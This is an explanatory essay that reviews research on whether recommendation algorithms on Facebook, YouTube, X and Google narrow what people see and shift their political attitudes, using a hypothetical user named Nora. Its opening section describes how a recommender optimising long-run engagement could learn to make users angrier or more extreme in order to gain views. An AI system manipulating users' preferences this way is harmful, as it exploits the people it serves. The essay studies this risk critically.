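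In the models so far, changes in the user are a side effect. A system that aims for engagement over months could also get more of it by causing such changes. Suppose Nora finishes 60% of the general local news videos she sees, so 100 of them would produce 60 completed views. The system could instead show her 100 furious videos about the ban. She finishes only 40% of the first 20, but by then she has developed a taste for them and finishes 80% of the other 80, for a total of 8 + 64 = 72 completed views.

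A system that chooses each video for its immediate chance of success would never start the series, but one that learns to maximise the total would if it had enough data to discover the pattern. It could do so without an engineer asking it to make Nora angry, and without any representation of anger or the car ban.

Jiang and colleagues' simulation includes an idealised system of this kind, the "Optimal Oracle". It picks the items in which the user's interest will grow fastest, regardless of what the user likes now. It maximised long-run clicks and drove interests to extremes faster than the other four systems. The researchers gave it the growth rates in advance, whereas a real platform would have to estimate them from noisy data on user behaviour.

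Making users more extreme can also make them easier to predict. In the same model, a user clicks half the time when their interest is 0, so any guess about the next click has a 50% chance of being right. When their interest is 3, a system that always predicts a click is right 95% of the time, and always predicting no click is just as accurate when their interest is −3. A reward for accuracy alone would therefore favour strong dislike as much as strong interest, while a reward for engagement favours only strong interest.

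Most current systems don't directly pursue this kind of long-run goal. X's ranking score, for example, adds up predicted responses to individual posts. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, methods that learn a whole recommendation strategy by trial and error remain largely experimental, and few platforms use them. But a company could accidentally create a similar incentive by repeatedly keeping whichever version of its algorithm retains the most users. It could end up with a version that retains users by changing their tastes, even if each version only predicts the next click.

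Nobody appears to have shown that repeated recommendation strengthens users' views on a live platform. The effect would be hard to detect from engagement data, because a user's clicks become more predictable both when the system changes their interests and when it learns their existing interests more accurately. Jiang and colleagues note that interests can't be observed directly, so a study would need a measure of them separate from clicks. A company could randomly assign users to a system with a short-term or a long-term goal and survey both groups about their views for several months. If the long-term system had changed people's views, the two groups should differ in their survey answers as well as their clicks.

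## Do recommendations narrow what people see, or do people narrow it themselves?

Nora's feed might be full of posts against the car ban because she follows the ban's opponents, because the platform ranks their posts first, or because she ignores everything else. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to separate these causes using six months of data on 10.1 million users. They scored each news article by the politics of the people who shared it and counted an article as seen if a link to it appeared on the user's screen.

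A summary by Facebook (2015) gives the average share that came from the other political side at each stage:

| Stage | From the other side |
|---|---|
| Friends | 23% |
| Hard news that friends shared | 29.5% |
| Hard news that appeared in the feed | 28.9% |
| Hard news that users clicked | 24.9% |

In a 2015 Facebook study, the share of news stories that opposed users' political views fell by 0.6 percentage points between what friends shared and what appeared in the feed, and by another 4 points between what appeared and what users clicked. Facebook's researchers concluded that people's friends and clicks limited their exposure to opposing views more than the feed's ranking did.

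The effects of ranking and clicking overlap more than the table suggests. People click more on items near the top of a list, so if Facebook placed opposing articles lower down, ranking would have caused some of the fall in clicks. The study also covered only people who described themselves as liberal or conservative on their profiles, a small minority of users.

A year later, Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao published *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, based on the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans. People's reading was further apart politically when they reached articles through social media or search engines than when they went directly to a news site, but they also saw more from the side they usually avoided. Both can happen because someone who only visits one moderate newspaper's home page sees little extreme material and little from the other side,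 while a social feed may add some of each. Most of the news reading in the study began at a home page, which limited both effects.

### How much of Facebook is like-minded?

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured what nearly all American adults on Facebook saw there between 26 June and 23 September 2020. For the median user, 50.4% of this content came from like-minded sources, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources in between.

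Facebook's software predicted each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score was the average score of the people who followed it or shared its posts, and a group's score was calculated similarly. Nyhan and colleagues classed friends, pages and groups as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above.

The researchers divided users at 0.5, with no middle category. A user who scored 0.51 therefore counted as conservative, so a page at 0.65 was classed as like-minded and a page at 0.35 as being on the other side, although the two were almost equally far from the user's score.

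The 50.4% figure is based on the politics of whoever posted the content, so if Nora's cousin shares her politics, the cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. The like-minded share was 55% for political posts and 47% for news.

Users also varied widely. About a fifth (20.6%) got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, while 23.1% got less than a quarter. Many Americans on Facebook were therefore in something like a mild echo chamber, and a minority were in a strong one. These figures do not establish whether Facebook's ranking was responsible, because they include no comparison feed.

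### A dispute about Facebook's ranking

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in their feeds with the news that did appear and the news they engaged with. Segregation, the extent to which liberals and conservatives saw different things, was high and increased from each stage to the next. Conservatives were also the only audience for a substantial part of the news.

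In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023), who co-wrote the 2015 study, objected to the conclusion that ranking had increased segregation. Messing pointed out that the result depended on whether the researchers counted websites or individual pages. If liberals all watched one YouTube video and conservatives all watched another, counting websites would show no segregation, because both groups visited YouTube, while counting pages would show complete segregation. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted pages, segregation was higher overall, but it was about the same before and after ranking.

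In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer argued that this overall result hid several differences. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by friends and pages, and among people with a strong interest in politics, but greatly reduced it in news from groups. Audiences also clustered more at the two political extremes after ranking, whether the researchers counted websites or pages.

The two sides also cited different results from a related experiment by Guess and colleagues, which compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. Messing noted that the ranked feed contained less like-minded political content, while González-Bailón and Lazer noted that it increased exposure to like-minded posts more than it reduced exposure to posts from the other side. Both results could be true, because most posts on Facebook are not political.

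Messing seems right that ranking had little overall effect on segregation when the researchers counted pages, the more precise method. The reply shows why this average is a poor guide to any one person's feed. If Nora gets most of her political news from groups, Facebook may be broadening what she sees while narrowing what her cousin sees from friends. Messing also accepts that Facebook's suggestions of friends, pages and groups could divide people before ranking begins. That division would not show up as an effect of the algorithm in any of these studies, because they take the user's connections as given.

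### Audits of YouTube and X

Audits with automated accounts have produced results that look quite different from those of the Facebook studies and from one another. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) examined the French "National News" section of YouTube from January 2022 until the first round of the presidential election that April. They ran more than 12,000 sessions, each in a browser with no viewing history. In each session, a bot picked a video at random, watched for about five minutes, and then let autoplay choose four more. The researchers recorded about 1.31 million recommendations.

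Among videos by politicians, those from the far left and far right dominated from the beginning. Moderate left, centrist and moderate right politicians each appeared fewer than 700 times in the whole study. The paper's counts for the far left and far right are inconsistent, but even the lowest are about 88,000 and 15,000 respectively.

Recommendations also tended to match the last video watched. The odds of a far-left recommendation were about 7 times as high after a far-left video, and the odds of a far-right recommendation were about 14 times as high after a far-right one. The political imbalance grew only slightly over the five videos, but the mix of sources changed more. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of videos by politicians and other YouTube creators rose by 27.5%, while recommendations of established news outlets fell by 28.6%.

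YouTube had no personal history on which to base its recommendations, so the political imbalance was not a filter bubble. It may not have been an effect of ranking either, because far-left politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon may have posted much more on YouTube than their moderate rivals. Figeac and colleagues did not measure how many videos each party had published, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the recommender from that of the available supply.

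Morosini and colleagues audited X using 1,120 accounts, with GPT-4o deciding how the invented users would react to posts. The accounts browsed the ranked For You feed and, for comparison, the chronological Following feed from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, which is 23.3% higher in relative terms.

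The researchers then separated the accounts by political leaning:

| Change in share from Following to For You | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

X amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. If it had been matching posts to people's politics, the left-leaning accounts should have received more left-leaning posts. The amplification still narrowed the feeds of right-leaning accounts, which showed more posts from their own side and fewer from the other.

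Ranking may not be the only reason for the difference. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and these may have leaned further right in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory.

Changing the age, gender or location available to X had no consistent effect across the 14 personas. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The effects may therefore vary by type of user, but the individual results are too uncertain to show which types are affected.

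### What automated accounts miss

GPT-4o could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. It could not reply, although replies carry a lot of weight in X's ranking. The time an account spent on each post depended on how long GPT-4o took to process it, not on interest. The instructions also required it to like a post, follow an author or read replies at least once every five posts, whereas a real person might scroll past fifty posts and stop without doing any of these.

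The accounts were also new, whereas a real user may have years of history. Each one started by following some of the accounts X suggested, so even the chronological feed partly reflected X's recommendations.

The YouTube bots were even simpler. They never searched or clicked, and they never stopped a video because of its content. Their sessions show where autoplay leads someone who watches every video it selects, but a real viewer might have left after the first one.

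Even with these limitations, the audits measure what the platforms served to such accounts, but it is risky to assume that the platforms would serve the same things to Nora. The audits also can't show what she would have watched without recommendations.

### Google results shown and clicked

Researchers can study real users rather than invented ones by recording what people are shown and what they do next. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved their Google results. They collected results from 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 in 2020.

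The researchers scored news sites from −1 to 1, according to whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter were more likely to share them. They gave more weight to sites near the top of the results. The gap between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats was smallest for what Google showed them:

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
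| Visited from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap for visits by any route is the same as the difference between Fox News and Breitbart on this scale. The gap for Google results is much closer to the 0.026 difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times.

Unreliable news was rare and followed a similar pattern. In 2020, 0.72% of the average participant's results pages contained at least one unreliable site, while such sites made up 2.03% of news visits that came from Google. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable news overall than independents did, but Google did not show them more of it once the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms.

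These results are good evidence against a strong political filter bubble in Google Search, at least among desktop users who agreed to install the extension. They are weaker evidence that people's free choices explain the rest, because visits by any route include articles people found on Facebook or Twitter, where another algorithm may have selected them.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also found that Google could broaden a news site's readership. The researchers placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and calculated the variance among each site's visitors. It averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so people who arrived through Google were more politically mixed. This measure doesn't show whether any one person read a wider variety of news.

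### Bots that begin by copying a person

A click on a recommendation does not prove that the recommendation caused the visit. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates that recommendations produced 10–30% of a site's activity counted all clicks on recommendations, so they were probably too high.

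The same problem arises when someone watches a recommended far-right video. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed it by making several copies of the same viewer. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. For each person they selected, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. The bots then separated for another 60 videos:

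- one continued to watch what the real person had watched
- one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar
- one chose at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations
- one chose at random from the top 15 recommendations on the homepage

The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and calculated:

Preference = score of the real person's videos − score of the recommended videos

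A positive number means the person's own choices were further to the right than the recommendations. For example, if Nora's next videos averaged 0.20 and the sidebar bot's averaged 0.08, her preference would be 0.12.

The researchers included many heavy viewers of far-right channels because an ordinary sample would have too few to study. Of the 125 people they copied, 93 had watched mostly far-right news and 32 had watched mostly centrist news. For centrist viewers, the four bots' paths differed little. For far-right viewers, all three sets of recommendations were more moderate than what the real person went on to watch, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. An additional experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

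Far-right viewing on YouTube often comes in bursts, and a burst predicts more of it later. The burst seems to reflect a change in the person's interests, rather than causing YouTube to overreact to a few videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied people who had just watched several far-right videos close together, and found that bots following YouTube's recommendations still ended up with more moderate videos than those people did.

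The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

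This is the strongest evidence here that people's choices matter more than YouTube's recommendations for partisan viewing. It applies only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce "borderline" content and misinformation. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and all videos from the same channel received the same score.

Treating the first bot's path as the person's own preference has a deeper problem. The real person was also using YouTube, and may have found those far-right channels through its recommendations a year earlier. If repeated recommendation can change people's interests, as some feedback-loop models assume, part of what the researchers call preference could be an effect of earlier recommendations. The person may also have clicked the one far-right video in a list of 30. A bot choosing at random would usually miss it, and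 the difference would count as preference even though YouTube had offered the video.

The result can be consistent with the French audit because Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what each person watched, while Figeac and colleagues recorded what YouTube showed to someone it had no information about. Suppose YouTube gave everyone a feed in which 20% of the news was far-right. Someone who would otherwise watch 80% far-right news would see less of it, and someone who would otherwise watch none would see more.

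### Search terms that lean one way

People can narrow what they see by the words they type, before any ranking begins. Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. If Nora searches for "car ban hurts shops", a search engine that looks for the most relevant pages will probably return pages that say so. It would do this for anyone who typed the same words, so the narrowing can happen without personalisation.

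In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned either way, depending on the topic. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they were trying to confirm what they believed, so most of this confirmation bias was apparently unintentional.

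Leung and Urminsky then tested whether search terms affect beliefs by assigning the terms at random. For example, some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, participants' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

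One possible explanation is that the search terms themselves influenced people, regardless of the results. To check this, the researchers told 251 people that they were seeing results for different searches about caffeine, but showed them all the same page. People's beliefs did not differ, whichever search they were told about.

The effect could also extend to behaviour. In a laboratory study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

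These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary searches, because most people's own search terms were neutral. A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Half searched in their own words, and the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. Balanced results therefore weakened the connection between old and new beliefs by about a seventh. Most of the connection remained, so search terms are only one reason people keep their beliefs.

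### Broadening the results

Asking people to correct the problem themselves had limited success. A second search did not weaken the link between old and new beliefs, although that study had only 130 participants. In another study, researchers asked people to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. When they asked before the search, the difference between people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks fell from 1.67 to 0.87 points on the study's rating scale.

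Changing the results worked more reliably. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly alternated results for the person's own term with results for a balanced one. People who used it rated caffeine more positively on average than people who saw only results for their own term (4.72 versus 4.22). They found the mixed results just as useful and relevant.

The researchers found a similar effect with two chatbots that answered questions about age and mental ability. One gave the most relevant answer and the other gave several perspectives. People's beliefs about how mental ability changes with age were more positive on average after the broader answers (3.98 compared with 3.40), and people again rated both kinds of answer equally useful.

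Both results show that broader information can change the average belief, but they do not directly show that people who started with opposite beliefs moved closer together. It is also hard to define balance for a search engine. The phrase "benefits and risks" works for caffeine, but no phrase is as obvious for a local dispute about cars, and adding an opposing page to every search would sometimes add a false one.

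Other research suggests that confirmation bias in search is not inevitable. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which online searches reduced belief in misinformation, whether or not the researchers had asked people to look for support for their view. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support. However, searching also worsened participants' feelings towards South Korea and Korean residents of Japan.

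*Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that the effect of one form of bias depended on how well people could judge health information online. Those with low skills spent less time on the results and opened fewer pages that contradicted their beliefs than a neutral group did. Those with high skills did the opposite. Neither group's beliefs changed much during the task.

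### Giving readers the controls

If a platform showed Nora what it had inferred about her, she could correct it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* with 102 American voters recruited in late 2021. Each participant answered questions about 11 political topics, then voted up or down on 30 news articles while a recommender learned from the votes. Half could also see which political leaning and topics the system currently favoured, and change both with sliders.

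The researchers used ratings of each article from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative). They measured extremeness as the average distance from 0, and diversity as how evenly the articles were spread over the five ratings. One can rise while the other falls. A list split equally between −2 and 2 has the maximum extremeness of 2 but a diversity of only 0.43, where 1 is an even spread. A list of only centrist articles scores 0 on both.

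Extremeness fell by 0.20 with the sliders and by 0.08 without them, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The effect of the sliders seemed to depend on where people started:

| Initial extremeness | Change with sliders | Change without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | Little change |
| High | −0.40 | Little change |

Some readers used the sliders to move away from the extremes and others to move towards them. Diversity fell by about the same amount with the sliders (0.17) as without them (0.16). Many readers who moved towards the centre replaced one narrow selection with another.

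The sliders did make people more aware that their recommendations lacked variety. But each starting group contained only 34 people, and the differences in the table would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The experiment also lasted about an hour, too short to show whether people would keep adjusting the sliders after the novelty wore off.

### The EU's option without profiling

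Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behaviour.

The law does not make this version the default or say how the platform should order the items instead. A platform could list posts from followed accounts by date, or show everyone in the country the same popular videos. Nora's chronological feed would still contain mostly posts against the car ban, because she chose to follow the people who write them. The popular videos might include more supporters of the ban, or they might have nothing to do with it.

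The French audit suggests that a feed without a personal history can also lean heavily in one direction. Figeac and colleagues therefore argue that the risk assessments required by the Digital Services Act should examine what platforms show by default, as well as the effects of personalisation. Turning off profiling would also do little to change the effect of search terms, since searching for "car ban hurts shops" would still lead Nora to pages about struggling shops.

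## Does changing a feed change what people believe?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and compared their political attitudes with those of people who kept the ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that the change greatly affected what people saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

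Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of Facebook's ranked feed and 48.1% of its chronological feed. Sources from the other political side also supplied less of the chronological feed, 18.7% compared with 20.7%. People in the chronological group spent less time on both platforms but showed no significant difference in affective polarization, disagreement about policy, knowledge of the election or voting.

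On Facebook, the chronological feed contained almost half as much uncivil content as the ranked feed, but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. If both kinds of content make people dislike their opponents, the two changes could have partly cancelled each other out.

A companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, also for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, reports that those people saw much less political news, clicked on partisan news less often and knew less about the news, but their attitudes did not change.

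### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber theory more directly. Their experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved down everything posted by friends, groups and pages that seemed to share the user's politics. The researchers chose the strongest setting that wouldn't leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

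On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacements came from sources in the political middle. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which slightly offset the change.

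After the election, the researchers compared the groups on eight main measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, 0.056, pointed towards a closer match between people's ideology and their votes and opinions of the candidates in the group that saw less like-minded content. None of the 272 subgroup comparisons was significant.

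The study could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to have missed a large one. A tiny effect could still matter if it accumulated. For example, 0.015 standard deviations every three months would add up to 0.6 over ten years. Nobody knows whether such effects accumulate or fade, and a three-month experiment is too short to show which happens.

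Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they only reduced like-minded content, because they considered it unethical to increase it. Showing people more of this content might worsen polarization even if reducing it does not help.

### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed Facebook's ranking while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Their control group used the ranked feed, so the changes may have made Facebook's ranking look better at limiting misinformation than it usually was.

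By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could explain almost half of the difference in untrustworthy content between the feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which means about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same length. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% after the election. If the measures caused all of that fall, the ranked feed would have contained 59/0.76 ≈ 78 such posts without them, so they would account for about 19 of the 41 posts separating the feeds.

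This probably overstates the measures' effect on the experiment, because the fall began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But Bagchi and colleagues suggest that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. The criticism concerns what people saw, but it also affects the findings on attitudes. If Facebook's usual ranking does polarize people, an experiment that compares a chronological feed with a temporarily cleaned-up ranked feed could miss that effect. The problem should be smaller for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, in which both groups had ranked feeds.

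Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent. Wagner still considered the studies rigorous.

### Half an hour of slanted videos

Liu and colleagues used their own imitation of YouTube so that they would not depend on a company. In four experiments on two political issues, just under 9,000 people chose from real YouTube recommendations that the researchers had altered to be either balanced or slanted. The slanted versions imitated filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. These slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on policy attitudes.

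The experiments included over 130,000 recommendations and 31,000 interactions with the site, but only about 14 recommendations and three or four interactions per person. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. If 1% of viewers moved one standard deviation towards an extreme and everyone else stayed the same, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for even the much more precise Facebook experiment to detect.

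Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that algorithms cause polarization. This is reasonable for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but less convincing for claims about years of use, which such short sessions cannot test.

### More and less hostility on X

The Facebook experiments changed feeds based on when posts appeared, who wrote them or whether they were reshares. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) selected posts by their content instead. *Science* published a later version of the study in November 2025.

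In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, called "hostile posts" here. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed before the intervention.

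The researchers left feeds unaltered for three days, then ran two experiments for a week, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that group saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 participants, the extension added hostile posts that matched each treated participant's own politics. It added a median of about five a day, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23.1%.

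Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, their ratings changed as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Survey after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

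The intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are stronger, because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74.2%) also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

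Piccardi and colleagues compare the change of 2.11 degrees to about three years of growth in American affective polarization. This gives a sense of scale, but a week with a different feed may not have reversed three years of polarization. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using X, and people who saw more hostile posts reported more. Neither group differed significantly from its controls in the emotions it reported afterwards.

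The control groups saw X's ordinary ranked feed. The experiment therefore shows that the amount of hostility in a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, but it does not show that X's ranking had increased that amount. Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter's two feeds is better evidence for that, because the ranked feed had a larger share of hostile political tweets.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

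*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the ranking itself. Users could already choose between X's For You and Following feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, and about 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

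Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched the algorithm on with people who left it off, and people who switched it off with people who left it on. The results on three topics were:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
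| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on all three. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had an estimated effect of 0.017, which was not significantly different from zero. That comparison included 3,759 people and the other only 1,206, so a shortage of data on switching off does not explain the difference.

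Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. The effect on opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be certain about differences between groups.

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts from political activists were up by 27% and posts from entertainment accounts by 21.5%, while posts from news organisations were down by 58%. Any of these differences could have affected opinions. People may have become more critical of Zelensky because they read more conservative posts about Ukraine or fewer news reports about the war.

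### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and off partly to the accounts people followed. After seven weeks, participants who had switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who had stayed on the chronological one. The increase was particularly clear for accounts of conservative political activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

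Suppose Nora has always used X's chronological feed. She follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her feed has 100 posts a day. She then tries the ranked feed, where she sees posts from five campaigners against the car ban. She follows all five, and each posts ten times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, it has 150 posts a day, and a third of them come from people she found through the ranked feed.

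If researchers recruited Nora at that point, they would record her as a user of the ranked feed who had switched to the chronological one. They might find that her opinion of the ban had not changed and conclude that the algorithm had no effect, even though it was still influencing what she read.

The researchers found some evidence of this in people's feeds. Even in the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had left it off. The sample was small, because only 599 participants supplied their feeds at the end.

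The explanation also fits experiments in which people leave a platform altogether, losing the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, people who deactivated it reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

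The evidence for persistence is still indirect. Gauthier and colleagues inferred it from people who had already been using the ranked feed, rather than from participants who switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have been the best test. The existing users differed from the chronological users in age, education and race, among other things. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't adjust for traits they did not measure. People who choose a chronological feed may want more control and may respond differently to new content.

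### Influence that does not echo the user

Among self-declared Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in X's chronological feed and 9.3% in its ranked one. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side in the ranked feed, as the left-leaning accounts did in Morosini and colleagues' audit, so the ranking did not simply give people more of what they already believed.

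A feed can therefore shift opinion in a direction that doesn't come from its audience's existing views. If X showed everyone in Nora's city slightly more posts against the car ban, opposition could grow even if the system had learned nothing about who supported the ban. Reducing personalisation would not prevent this.

People's existing views still mattered. Republicans and independents, who were presumably more receptive to conservative arguments, seem to have been the ones who changed their minds. For both political groups, the ranked feed also increased posts from activists on their own side more than posts from activists on the other side.

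The study does not establish why X promoted conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging content, which happened to be conservative at the time, rather than directly persuading users of an ideology. He may be right about how the ranking works, but a system that ranks posts without regard to politics can still change people's political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Elon Musk had bought Twitter before the experiment but did not endorse Trump until the following year. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company.

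### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Experiment | Platform and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 3 months | A third less like-minded content | None detected |
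| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube, 15–30 minutes | Slanted recommendations | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party |
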